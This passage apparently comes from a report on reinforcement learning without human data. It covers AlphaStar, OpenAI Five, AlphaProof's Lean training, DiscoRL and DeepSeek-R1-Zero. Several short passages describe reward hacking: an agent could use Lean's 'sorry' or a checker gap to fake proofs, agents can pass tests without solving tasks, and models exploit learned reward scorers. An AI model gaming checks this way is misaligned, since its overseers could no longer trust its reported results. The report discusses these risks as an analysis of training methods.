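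Human data did not obviously stop AlphaStar from finding new ideas. Its mix of units kept changing during training, and Diego Schwimer, a professional player, called its play "unimaginably unusual". But an agent penalized for unusual actions might miss the best strategies, and AlphaStar remained weaker than the best human players. It is unclear from the results whether human data kept it from reaching their level, because no agent trained without human data came close to that level.

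### OpenAI Five learned without human games

OpenAI had more success without human games in Dota 2, another complex video game. Two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base, and much of the map is hidden. A game takes about 20,000 steps, and the agent chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at a typical step. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which started from random weights and learned by self-play. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. Many opponents quit early, but excluding those games, it still won 99%.

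So learning a complicated game with hidden information does not always require human games, though OpenAI supplied human knowledge in other ways. Its team used their familiarity with the game to design a reward that included points for collecting resources and killing enemy heroes. Hand-written rules chose which items to buy, and the agent could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI (2018) also assigned heroes to parts of the map at random during training and penalised them for leaving, so that the agent would try different strategies.

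The extra rewards reduce the exploration problem because the agent can reach them sooner than the final goal. In the 20-choice example, suppose the agent also gets a reward after every five correct choices. Choosing at random, it reaches the first reward about once in 32 attempts. If it could learn each group of five from a single success, it would need about 4 × 32 = 128 attempts to learn the whole sequence, compared with about a million without the extra rewards. But whoever designs the rewards has to know which intermediate steps lead towards the goal. A badly chosen reward could teach the agent to keep collecting resources and never attack.

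OpenAI tested how much the designed reward mattered in a simpler one-against-one version of Dota 2. With a reward only for winning or losing, the agent trained about ten times more slowly and reached a lower level, though still that of a semi-professional. This is one of the more encouraging results for Silver because the agent reached that level without human games or intermediate rewards, although the game was much smaller than the one AlphaStar played.

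In another experiment, OpenAI changed the game, the network and the training method more than twenty times over ten months, carrying over the agent's existing skills each time. It then trained a new agent from random weights on the final version. With about a fifth of the computing power, the new agent won over 98% of its games against the old one. Berner and colleagues conclude that the old agent had levelled off at a lower level of skill. This fits Silver's worry that a poor start can do lasting harm, although the old agent started with an outdated version of the game rather than human data. It also suggests that an agent meant to never stop learning may sometimes do better by starting again.

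### Later work on StarCraft

Later StarCraft researchers continued to use human replays. The agent in *TStarBot-X* (2020) spent 43 hours learning to imitate people, then trained on 1,500 games involving stronger players before it entered a league. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) relied more on human data and proposed a benchmark for agents that learn from a fixed collection of replays.

*Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) gave LLM coding agents a description of StarCraft II, access to the game and an empty file. The agents had no starter code and, unlike AlphaStar, no replays. They wrote programs, tested them in the game and revised them, and the finished programs played without calling an LLM. At the highest built-in difficulty, where the opponent cheats, three programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played 16 test games each and won 16, 5 and 12.

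These programs never faced ranked human players, so they may be far below AlphaStar. But the agents explored much more efficiently than they would have by varying their actions at random. In one session, an agent noticed that it had almost run out of time before winning a game. It found that its army was wandering because it had no record of where the enemy's buildings were. It added a systematic search of the map and won the retest in 67% less game time.

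This shows that an agent can do without human games if it has enough other knowledge, but not that it can do without human data. The LLMs learned from human text how to program and investigate faults, and probably a good deal about StarCraft. Ineffable's agent would have to acquire those abilities first.

### What this means for a superlearner

In DeepMind's test, an agent without human data made almost no progress at StarCraft, even though the game has exact rules, a clear winner and an opponent that improves with the agent. A superlearner would face harder problems, since a scientific discovery can depend on a long series of experiments that look useless until the last one works. Ineffable's large cluster will not help much if its agent explores at random.

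Better exploration could change this. In a simulator, designers can start the agent one choice away from the reward, then two choices away, and so on. The agent needs about two attempts at each stage, or 40 for all 20 choices, if it remembers what it has learned. But the designers must already know where the reward is, so this method works much less well for finding a theory nobody has thought of than for teaching an agent to walk or to win at StarCraft.

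Rewarding an agent for improving its predictions, a form of curiosity, does not require anyone to know the best strategy. The agent might build aircraft because it cannot yet predict what they do, even while it loses games with them. But it would also be rewarded for improving predictions that do not help it win. An agent that plans with a learned model, as MuZero does, could try long sequences of actions without playing them out, but a model trained only on ground battles will predict air battles badly. Ineffable needs a method that finds promising unfamiliar actions without human examples, and AlphaStar's developers, including Silver, did not have one in 2019.

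## How AlphaProof combined a pretrained model with reinforcement learning

AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, also began with human data, but reinforcement learning took it much further from its human examples than it took AlphaStar. In July 2024, AlphaProof produced most of the solutions in an entry that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta and Laurent Sartran led its development, and Silver advised the team.

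### Lean as a source of reward

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A user states a theorem and then proves it with a series of *tactics*, commands that each carry out a step. Lean keeps a list of *goals*, the statements still to prove, with the assumptions available for each. A tactic can prove a goal, replace it with simpler ones, or fail with an error message. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

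In a small example from *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), a and b are natural numbers with b = 0, and the goal is a − b = a. One tactic uses the assumption to replace b with 0, which leaves a − 0 = a. Another simplifies the left side and closes the goal. If the assumption were b = 1, the first tactic would leave a − 1 = a, which no tactic could close.

This makes proving a theorem a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the text of the open goals, the action is the text of a tactic, and Lean computes the next state. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026), AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, with no discount, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, every part needs a proof, but only the longest proof counts towards the return. If two parts need 3 and 5 more tactics, the return from just before the split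 is −1 − 5 = −6. The value function estimates this return, so an estimate near 0 means the proof is almost finished.

Nobody has to read a proof to reward it, but the reward still depends on the software around the checker. Lean's "sorry" command closes any goal, so that people can leave gaps while they work. An agent could use it to make any statement appear proved. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a real proof must not contain "sorry".

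Kripner and Straka found a subtler gap when they built NanoProof, a much smaller, open system based on AlphaProof's method. The tool that connected their prover to Lean did not fully check each step, and it accepted 12 invalid proofs. One was for a true statement, that an equation has the solution 47/24, but Lean rejected the proof when run outside the tool. Kripner and Straka closed the gap and now check every finished proof separately.

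### Four stages of training

DeepMind published AlphaProof's method in Nature in November 2025. The team first pretrained a neural network on hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematical text, much as LLM developers do.

The network then learned to imitate human proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Each training example paired a list of goals with the tactic a person had used next. Silver and Sutton give a figure of about 100,000 human proofs, which fits the library's size. For NanoProof, Kripner and Straka extracted 92,927 proofs with about 287,000 steps from a recent version of the library, but had to leave out roughly a tenth of the proofs written with tactics.

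These two stages address the exploration problem that AlphaStar could not overcome without human data. NanoProof's network chooses among 50,441 tokens, so a random sequence of three tokens would match a particular three-token tactic about once in 128 trillion attempts. Kripner and Straka also train their network on human material first, because producing valid and varied tactics is hard in itself.

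In the third stage, the team needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. A version of Gemini, trained further for this task, translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million Lean statements. The translations did not have to be accurate. For example, if a problem asks for a proof that n² > n for every whole number above 1, and the translation leaves out "above 1", the new statement is false because 1² is not greater than 1. AlphaProof can still learn something by disproving it.

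The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, which used a modified version of AlphaZero's tree search. A tactic can be almost any piece of text, so the network proposed a limited number and Lean discarded the ones that failed. If a tactic split a goal, the search first explored the part that looked hardest, since the longest branch determined the return. Each proof or disproof that passed the checker became training data. The policy learned to propose the tactics that had worked, and the value function learned to predict how many steps remained.

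The team built a scheduler to replace the evenly matched opponent that self-play provides. It prioritises problems that AlphaProof has not solved or solves only sometimes, and allows longer searches for those AlphaProof has repeatedly failed to solve. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), this training lasted for weeks before the competition.

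Kripner and Straka list the computation reported for AlphaProof in TPU-days, each equal to one of Google's chips running for a day. Translating the problems took 100,000 TPU-days, and reinforcement learning took 80,000. They list only 10 TPU-days for "base training", which seems too low to include the pretraining. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, so even a small network with a billion weights would need 1.2 × 10²¹ operations for 200 billion tokens. At the chip speed Kripner and Straka assume, 10 TPU-days provide at most about 0.8 × 10²¹. The 10 TPU-days may cover only training the network to imitate Mathlib.

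### Extra training on one hard problem

When the fully trained AlphaProof cannot solve a problem, it can train further to solve that one problem. An LLM first writes many variants of it. Some are easier or more general, some replace one mathematical object with another, and some make small changes to the assumptions. AlphaProof then practises on the variants and the original, and updates its network whenever it finds a proof. DeepMind calls this *test-time reinforcement learning*.

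An agent that never solves the original problem has no success to learn from, but it may be able to solve an easier variant, and the steps that worked there may help it solve a harder one. The method doesn't require anyone to know the proof in advance, but it does require an LLM that can write sensible variants, which the LLM learned to do from human mathematics.

Kripner and Straka estimate that this extra training takes 500 TPU-days per problem, so finishing within three days would require about 170 chips. The training partly provides the continual learning that Silver and Sutton want, since the network's weights change while it works on a task. However, AlphaProof starts each problem from the same general network, so what it learns on one problem does not carry over to the next.

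### One problem from statement to checked proof

Problem 1 of the 2024 Olympiad, which appears with a solution in Chen's *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024), asks for every real number α (alpha) such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

Lean experts translated the problem by hand. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion among Lean users, confirms that AlphaProof received a statement of roughly the form "the set of all α with this property = ___", with the answer left blank, so the system had to find the answer as well as prove it. The checker alone cannot distinguish a useful answer from a useless one, because it would also accept "the set of all α with this property", which is correct but only restates the question.

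According to a passage from the Nature paper quoted in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), the team asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for hundreds of candidate answers, giving it hand-written examples and letting it run Python programs. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each candidate. "All whole numbers" would fail quickly, because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd. The correct answer is the even integers, including 0 and the negative ones.

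A proof has to show that every even integer works and that no other number does. The short proof given here may differ from AlphaProof's. If α = 2k for some integer k, the sum is 2k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1), which is a multiple of n.

For the other half, subtracting an even integer from α changes the sum by a multiple of n, so only values between 0 and 2 need checking. Suppose first that α is below 1, and let m be the first whole number for which mα is at least 1. The first m − 1 terms are 0 and the mth is 1, so the sum is 1, which is not a multiple of m. For example, if α = 0.4, then m is 3 and the sum is 0 + 0 + 1.

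If α is at least 1, let m instead be the first whole number for which m(2 − α) is greater than 1. The terms then add up to m² − 1, one less than a multiple of m. With α = 1.6, m is again 3, and the sum is 1 + 3 + 4 = 8.

In Lean, one tactic would split the theorem into its two halves, and others would split the second half into cases. The search can work on the resulting goals separately. Once AlphaProof has proved every goal, Lean checks the complete proof, so the answer's correctness doesn't depend on how Gemini guessed it.

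### The 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem (Problems 1, 2 and 6). Problem 6 was the hardest in the competition, and only five of the 609 contestants solved it. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved Problem 4, the geometry problem, within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

The Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee, marked the four solutions. They gave each full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Gowers said finding one of the constructions was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

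The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. According to Google DeepMind, its systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, so they matched a silver medallist's score under different conditions. Later systems have done better, including a version of Gemini that reached gold-medal standard a year later (Luong and Lockhart, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025).

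### Where human knowledge entered

AlphaProof found its own proofs, but it relied on human knowledge throughout training and during the competition.

| Source | What people supplied | Could an agent do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lean and Mathlib | Rules of logic, definitions, proved theorems and automatic tactics | In principle it could start from a few axioms, but its proofs would be much longer |
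| Pretraining | Code and mathematical text | Perhaps, if designers let it choose only from valid tactics |
| Imitation | About 100,000 proofs | Perhaps, if it began with very easy theorems |
| Training problems | About a million problems that people thought worth asking | Only with another source of worthwhile problems |
| Gemini | The text behind its translations, guesses and variants, plus hand-written examples | It would need its own way to guess answers and invent variants |
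| Competition statements | Translation into Lean by experts | Not if it is to answer questions that people ask |

People also chose the reward and designed the search, as they would for any agent. Even the translation by hand involved choices. *IMO Lean formalization conventions* recommends keeping definitions separate from the theorem and criticises the 2024 statements for turning definitions into assumptions of a single theorem.

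The training problems may be the hardest item to replace. One participant in Wieser's discussion imagined a version closer to AlphaZero that would receive only the Lean library and instructions to prove theorems, but did not know whether this was possible. Such an agent would have to decide what was worth proving. AlphaProof did not have to, because all 80 million of its statements came from problems that people had posed.

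### AlphaProof and the two claims

AlphaProof shows that trial and error can greatly improve a pretrained network when the reward is reliable. This offers little support for Silver's first claim, that LLMs alone will not reach superintelligence, because a pretrained network with heavy reinforcement learning is the approach he is betting against.

AlphaProof gives no direct support to the second claim, that an agent without human data will succeed. DeepMind's announcement reports no version of AlphaProof that started from random weights. AlphaGeometry 2 is slightly better evidence for Silver's claim, because its language model was trained from scratch on computer-generated problems. But people wrote the rules of geometry into its reasoning engine, which is much easier for plane geometry than for most of science.

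The strangest parts of AlphaProof's proofs bear on whether human data limits a system to human habits. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn noticed that the proof of Problem 2 opens with an induction on the number 12. Induction normally proves a statement for every whole number by showing that each case follows from the one before. AlphaProof did all the substantive work in the first case, and the remaining step was trivial. Other parts used symbols that had no effect, or syntax that an experienced Lean user did not know was valid. Kim Morrison, another participant, thought this looked more like "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" than a model copying human proofs.

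Morrison's reading is persuasive, and it is awkward for Ineffable. AlphaProof began by copying people and still ended up with a style no person would choose, so that start did not confine its style. This is weaker evidence about ideas than about style, because Olympiad problems need only a small, well-defined set of techniques, as Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist in the same discussion, pointed out.

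A later comparison favoured the approach that used more human data. Tsoukalas and colleagues built an agent in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general LLM, wrote proofs in Lean, read the error messages and tried again. It solved all nine test problems, which were open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and others. AlphaProof, a specialised system built on AlphaZero's search, solved none when it ran its tree search alone. Smaller Gemini models also solved none. The test was somewhat unfair to AlphaProof, because the researchers had picked the nine problems after a more elaborate Gemini-based agent solved them, and tree search alone presumably did not include the extra training on variants.

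AlphaProof remained useful as an assistant to the elaborate agent, which could send it smaller goals and also kept a shared pool of attempts to improve on. On two of the harder problems, this agent cost between a fifth and a half as much as the simple loop.

### Fields without a proof checker

Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, and this reliability matters more on harder problems, where correct answers are rarer. Suppose an agent finds a correct answer once in 10,000 attempts, and its checker passes every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. The checker would pass one correct answer and about 100 wrong ones, so the agent would be rewarded mostly for wrong answers, even though the checker is right 99% of the time.

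Repeating the check helps if the errors are independent. Three such checks in a row would pass a wrong answer only once in a million attempts, and about 99% of the accepted answers would be correct. Repetition does not help with a consistent flaw, such as the gap in NanoProof's software, because the same wrong answer passes every time. An agent in training is likely to find such flaws, since it earns a reward for doing so.

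Even in mathematics, a proof checker verifies only the formal statement it is given, which may differ from the intended problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes an audit in which Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh found systematic differences between a standard set of Lean problems and the originals. Tsoukalas and colleagues encountered a similar mismatch with a problem posed by the mathematician Ben Green. Their agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent later settled that version too, after the researchers supplied a possible counterexample.

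The checker also needs a library that covers the subject. Chen and Jiang explain that AlphaProof left geometry to a separate system because Mathlib had too little of the plane geometry that Olympiads use. In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their successes were still concentrated in areas where the library was well developed. When research introduces new concepts, someone has to define them in Lean first.

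Programming comes closest to mathematics, because a computer can run a program against tests in seconds. But tests cover only some inputs, and an agent can learn to pass them without solving the task. A formal proof that the program is correct would remove that problem, if someone had specified exactly what the program should do.

In physics or biology, Lean can confirm that a result follows from a theory but not that the theory is true. For example, it would accept a valid derivation from Newton's laws of a particle's motion near the speed of light, where those laws fail. Only an experiment can reveal that error, and experimental results are noisy. An agent that learned from them would need repeated measurements, preferably with different instruments, because a faulty one could produce the same error every time.

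## DiscoRL and the machine discovery of learning rules

AlphaGo, AlphaStar and AlphaProof found their own moves and proofs, but they learned using rules that researchers had written. With DiscoRL, DeepMind tried to automate writing those learning rules too. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published the work in Nature in October as *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Silver was one of the nine authors, and Junhyuk Oh, one of the four lead authors, now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable. The search for a learning rule used no human games or text, so DiscoRL is closer to the company's plan than AlphaStar or AlphaProof.

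### A rule that people wrote

A *learning rule* is the formula for updating an agent from its experience. The best-known example is *temporal-difference learning*. In the corridor example, it moved each room's value estimate part of the way towards the latest reward plus the discounted estimate for the next room.

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, illustrates the method with a commuter who keeps predicting how long the drive home will take. The value is the predicted minutes remaining, the reward is the minutes the latest stage took, and there is no discount.

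| Situation | Minutes so far | Predicted minutes to go |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 0 | 30 |
| Reaching the car, in rain | 5 | 35 |
| Leaving the highway | 20 | 15 |
| Stuck behind a truck | 30 | 10 |
| Entering the home street | 40 | 3 |
| Home | 43 | 0 |

With a learning rate of 0.5, the rule moves each estimate halfway toward the new one. The commuter reaches the car after 5 minutes and expects the rest of the trip to take 35, for a total of 40, so the rule immediately raises the office estimate from 30 to 35. On leaving the highway, the commuter expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later the commuter expects another 10, for a total of 20, so the rule raises that estimate to 17.5. A rule that waited until arrival would raise it to 19, because the rest of the trip actually took 23 minutes. Silver wants to build an agent whose experience never ends, so it could not wait for a final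 outcome before learning.

In this rule, people chose to have the agent predict the total reward still to come and correct each prediction using the next one, which is called *bootstrapping*. People must also decide how the predictions change the policy, for instance by making an action more likely when its result is better than predicted. DiscoRL uses a search to determine much of this.

### An inner loop and an outer loop

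In DiscoRL, a neural network called the *meta-network* takes the place of the formula. It reads a short stretch of an agent's play, including the rewards, any endings and the agent's own outputs at each step. It works backwards from the last step, so what it does about an action can depend on what followed. It then produces targets, and the agent's weights move to bring its outputs closer to them. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the Nature paper, gives the agent's loss in simplified form:

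L = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

Here π is the policy, y is a set of predictions about the current situation, z is a set of predictions about each possible action, and the hats mark the meta-network's targets. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which AlphaStar's penalty also used. L_aux covers two other outputs, one of which is an ordinary value function. Each divergence falls to 0 as the agent's output reaches its target.

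This is the inner loop. The meta-network receives the agent's outputs rather than the screen image, so it can train agents in games with quite different pictures and controls.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its targets are useless. The outer loop improves them. Many agents train at once, each in its own environment and all under the same meta-network, and the system works out how a small change to the meta-network would affect the reward they earn. With η (eta) for the meta-network's weights, θ for an agent's weights and J for its expected reward, the calculation is

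∇_η J = (∇_η θ)(∇_θ J)

The first factor is how much the agent changes when the rule changes, and the second is how much the reward changes when the agent changes. For example, if raising one of the rule's weights, η, moves one of the agent's weights 0.2 times as far, and each unit of increase in the agent's weight adds 10 points of reward, the product is 2 and this agent would gain from a higher η. If the product for an agent in another game is −1, the average is 0.5 and the system still raises η slightly. In practice, the system does this for every weight and follows the effects through a series of agent updates.

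Each agent trains for 20 million to 200 million steps before a new one with random weights replaces it. After the search, the meta-network can train agents in new games with its own weights fixed.

DiscoRL resembles evolution in that a slow process shapes a fast learner. Unlike pretraining, which Karpathy describes as a substitute for evolution, it needs no human text. But a new agent inherits only the learning rule, which contains no knowledge of any particular game, so the agent still begins by acting at random.

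### What the agents learned to predict

Nobody gave y and z a meaning. The search had to find something worth predicting and a way to use it.

An earlier version, described in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), showed that this was possible. It searched for a rule in 15 toy environments, mostly small grids with objects to collect. The agents updated every 20 steps, but some episodes lasted 2,000 steps, so the rule could connect an action with a distant reward only if the agent's 30 predictions carried the information back.

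The team trained a small network to estimate the true values from the predictions, and it was almost as accurate as temporal-difference learning at the agents' discount of 0.995. It could also recover the values at lower discounts, which a single value estimate cannot supply. For example, at 0.995, a reward of 1 received 20 steps later is worth 0.905, the same as an immediate reward of 0.905. At a discount of 0.9, the later reward is worth only 0.12 while the immediate one is still worth 0.905, so an agent that tracks both discounts can distinguish them. When the team supplied a conventional value function and let the search find only the policy update, the resulting rule performed much worse.

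DiscoRL's designers gave its agents a conventional value function, so the search had less to rediscover and could look for useful additions. Oh and colleagues found that the new predictions identify large rewards before they arrive. The predictions also carry information about the future *entropy* of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. A policy that gives four actions equal probabilities has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that gives a single action 97% and the others 1% each has an entropy of 0.24 bits.

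The predictions depend on different parts of the screen than the policy or the value function does. Changing an agent's later predictions also strongly changes the targets for its earlier ones, so the search had independently discovered a form of bootstrapping. The meaning of each prediction is still only partly clear. A person cannot see why the meta-network works by reading it, as they can with the temporal-difference formula.

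### Results on games

The team ran two large searches. One used 57 Atari games and produced Disco57. The other produced Disco103 using the same games plus ProcGen (16 games with randomly generated levels) and DMLab-30 (30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds).

On Atari, Disco57 reached an *interquartile mean* (the average of the middle half of the results) of 13.86, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. Disco57 beat the earlier published rules, including MuZero's, and trained agents in less time than MuZero. MuZero's 2019 median of about 20 is not comparable, because a median is a different kind of average and MuZero had trained for much longer.

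Disco57's Atari score slightly overstates how good the rule is, because the search had tuned it on those same 57 games, so the other tests are more informative.

| Test | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 13.86 | About the same |
| ProcGen | Beat published methods without using these games in its search | Better, but its search included these games |
| Crafter, a survival game | Competitive | Human level |
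| NetHack, a dungeon game | Third on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest | Better |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Weaker than Disco103 | Close to MuZero, the best method |

The NetHack result is impressive because Disco57's agents had no hand-designed intermediate rewards, which OpenAI Five had needed for the full version of Dota 2. But every agent in the table trained on its game from random weights, so only the learning rule carried over from one game to another, not the skills.

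Oh and colleagues report that rules improve when the search uses more experience and more environments, and when those environments are more varied and complex. Comparing the two searches does not separate these causes, because Disco103's search had almost twice the computing power as well as more variety. It used 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips for 60 hours, while the other used 1,024 cores for 64 hours. The 2020 experiments also suggest that variety helps. Rules from more toy environments did better on Atari, and adding one particular kind, in which the first action decides a reward at the end, helped a great deal. The best of those rules beat humans on 14 Atari games but was behind standard algorithms overall.

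The search for Disco103 used 5,120 core-days, about 6% of the 80,000 TPU-days reported for AlphaProof's reinforcement learning, although the chips may differ. The search for Disco57 produced its best version after about 600 million steps per game, roughly as many as three ordinary training runs would use. That is about 34 billion steps across 57 games, far too many to carry out as laboratory experiments. A company that wanted a learning rule for doing science would therefore have to find it in simulation and hope that it worked on real experiments.

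### What people still supplied

People chose the games, which came with scores, and designed the agents' networks, the value function, the use of targets and the method that drives the outer loop. The dependence on a human-designed outer-loop method may matter less than it seems, because a search can find a rule better than the one driving it. The 2020 rule beat a standard hand-designed algorithm on most of its training environments, although a simple hand-designed method guided the search.

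The need for reward is more serious. If no agent ever receives a reward, the outer loop has no basis for choosing between changes to the meta-network. DiscoRL therefore can't solve AlphaStar's exploration problem by searching on StarCraft alone. But it might find a rule on easier tasks that explores better on harder ones, which would be very valuable to Ineffable.

The published tests were also games with a fixed set of actions and a clear score, so they do not address The Next Web's objection that nobody has shown reinforcement learning working where the goal is open-ended and the reward is ambiguous.

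### Tests by other researchers in 2026

Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (2025) code release includes Disco103's weights, so outsiders can train agents with the finished rule. Several did so in 2026, but their studies did not repeat the full search, and the evidence for the main Atari result still comes from DeepMind's own work.

In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested whether the discovered rule, Disco103, helps with exploration. In DeepSea, a standard puzzle, an agent reaches the reward only by making the right choice at every step. At a depth of 12, an agent choosing at random succeeds once in 4,096 attempts. Disco103 solved the puzzle at this depth in 12 of 15 runs, and the hand-designed algorithms A2C and DQN each did so in 11. All three became unreliable at greater depths. In a separate test at depth 12 with 12,000 attempts per run, Disco103 found the reward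 in 11 of 15 runs and A2C in all 15. On this small puzzle, at least, the discovered rule explores no better than older ones.

Luo's other results are mixed. Disco103's meta-network has a memory that lasts from one update to the next. With the memory intact, agents learned a simple catching game when Luo multiplied the rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after each update, agents learned only with factors from 1 to 1,000. This tolerance would help with the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton propose, which might change from heartbeats to exam marks.

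Luo also reversed the controls of the catching game halfway through training. DQN did slightly better than Disco103 when both had stores of past experience with the same capacity. Disco103 had recovered much better in an earlier comparison, but DQN was then learning from a larger store, with much of its experience from before the reversal.

All 30 of Luo's runs on the full Atari version of Pong failed. A check of the agent's network showed that its first layer had stopped responding to the screen. The most likely cause is therefore a fault in the setup for those runs, and the failures are only weak evidence against DeepMind's results.

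Disco103 also looks less impressive in smaller agents. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared it with DQN on six tasks, using small networks that read a list of numbers instead of images. DQN scored higher on four, including Breakout (9.2 against 1.6), and Disco103 on the other two. The agents trained for only 4 million steps, so Disco103's advantage may depend on larger networks or longer training.

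Gaspard's main experiment bears more directly on Ineffable, because it replaced human-designed games with random ones. In each game, one random neural network determined how the world changed, and two others determined the reward. Gaspard kept 16 games that DQN could learn and ran a small DiscoRL search on them, with about 225 million steps. The resulting rule trained better agents than the random rule it started from on all 26 games tested, including the six designed by people. In a lunar landing game, the average score rose from −185 to 47, though DQN reached 188.

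This was a single search, and DQN stayed ahead on most games. Still, a superlearner would need a supply of environments that nobody has to design one by one. Gaspard's games gave a reward at every step and ended after 128 steps, so they offered little practice at finding a distant reward, which is what AlphaStar lacked without human data.

Disco103 has also trained agents alongside partners that were learning too, although the search that discovered it never required this. Luo and Li (2026) tested it in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* using Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. MAPPO, a standard algorithm for teams, scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with but 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, whereas Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. Its results with simulated robots were less clear. In a short navigation experiment,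 the team improved by 1.07 points, but the improvement came from the partner, because the Disco103 agent did slightly worse than before when Luo and Li paired it with the partner's original, untrained version.

### Learning rules written by language models

Other researchers now use LLMs to write learning rules as ordinary code. They train agents with each candidate rule and build on the best. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) reports competitive rules that do not rely on a predefined temporal-difference structure. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) starts from three established algorithms and improves all of them. In some cases, the improved version completes tasks at which the original failed. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) applies the idea to the training of LLMs themselves. It started from a standard algorithm called GRPO, tested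 64 candidates and found changes that substantially improved mathematical reasoning.

Rules of this kind have a practical advantage over a meta-network because people can read, check and edit them. An LLM starts with knowledge of decades of published algorithms, while DiscoRL's search starts with random weights. This reliance on human knowledge makes the LLM approach an awkward fit for Ineffable. The company could reasonably answer that a tool its engineers use is not training data for the agent, since people have always drawn on other people's papers to write learning rules.

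### What Oh's appointment suggests

Kahn infers from Oh's hiring that Ineffable will use automated research on reinforcement learning to speed up its work. Ineffable has not confirmed this, but it is plausible because Oh, Silver and Wojciech Czarnecki, who leads Ineffable's science team, all co-wrote the 2020 paper, and NVIDIA expects Ineffable to need new training algorithms. But Oh also led reinforcement learning on AlphaStar, which would be reason enough to hire him for the same job at Ineffable.

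If Ineffable takes this route, it may not be free to copy DiscoRL exactly. The Nature paper discloses pending patent applications and Google's ownership. The released code's open licence includes patent rights, but those may not extend to a new system built on the same idea.

Ineffable would also have to change how the search evaluates rules. DiscoRL's agents trained for at most 200 million steps before new ones replaced them, so the search did not select for rules that still work after 200 billion. Testing for that would require running each agent a thousand times longer.

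## What language models trained with reinforcement learning have achieved

Unlike Ineffable, the developers of leading LLMs still begin with human text, and they have added more and more reinforcement learning afterwards. In 2026 such models proved, or helped to prove, theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for generations. Silver has to explain these results, because Ineffable's case depends on the idea that human knowledge limits a system that learns from it.

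### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from its own answers

The clearest published example of this training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a pretrained model and trained it on mathematics, programming and logic problems with answers that a program could check. It skipped the usual earlier stage of showing the model worked examples of good reasoning, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. Silver makes much the same argument, but DeepSeek applied it only to the worked examples and kept the pretraining.

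For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with reasoning and a final result. A program checked the final results. The model also received a reward for formatting its answers correctly, but the reasoning was not scored. DeepSeek chose not to train a second network to score answers because it had seen models learn to exploit such networks during long training runs.

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared the 16 answers with each other. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, that answer's *advantage* is

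Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other twelve get 0, ignoring the reward for layout. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. The change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

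| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

Rare successes and rare mistakes therefore have a large effect on training. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO needs no value function, because the group's average reward shows how well the model normally does on that question.

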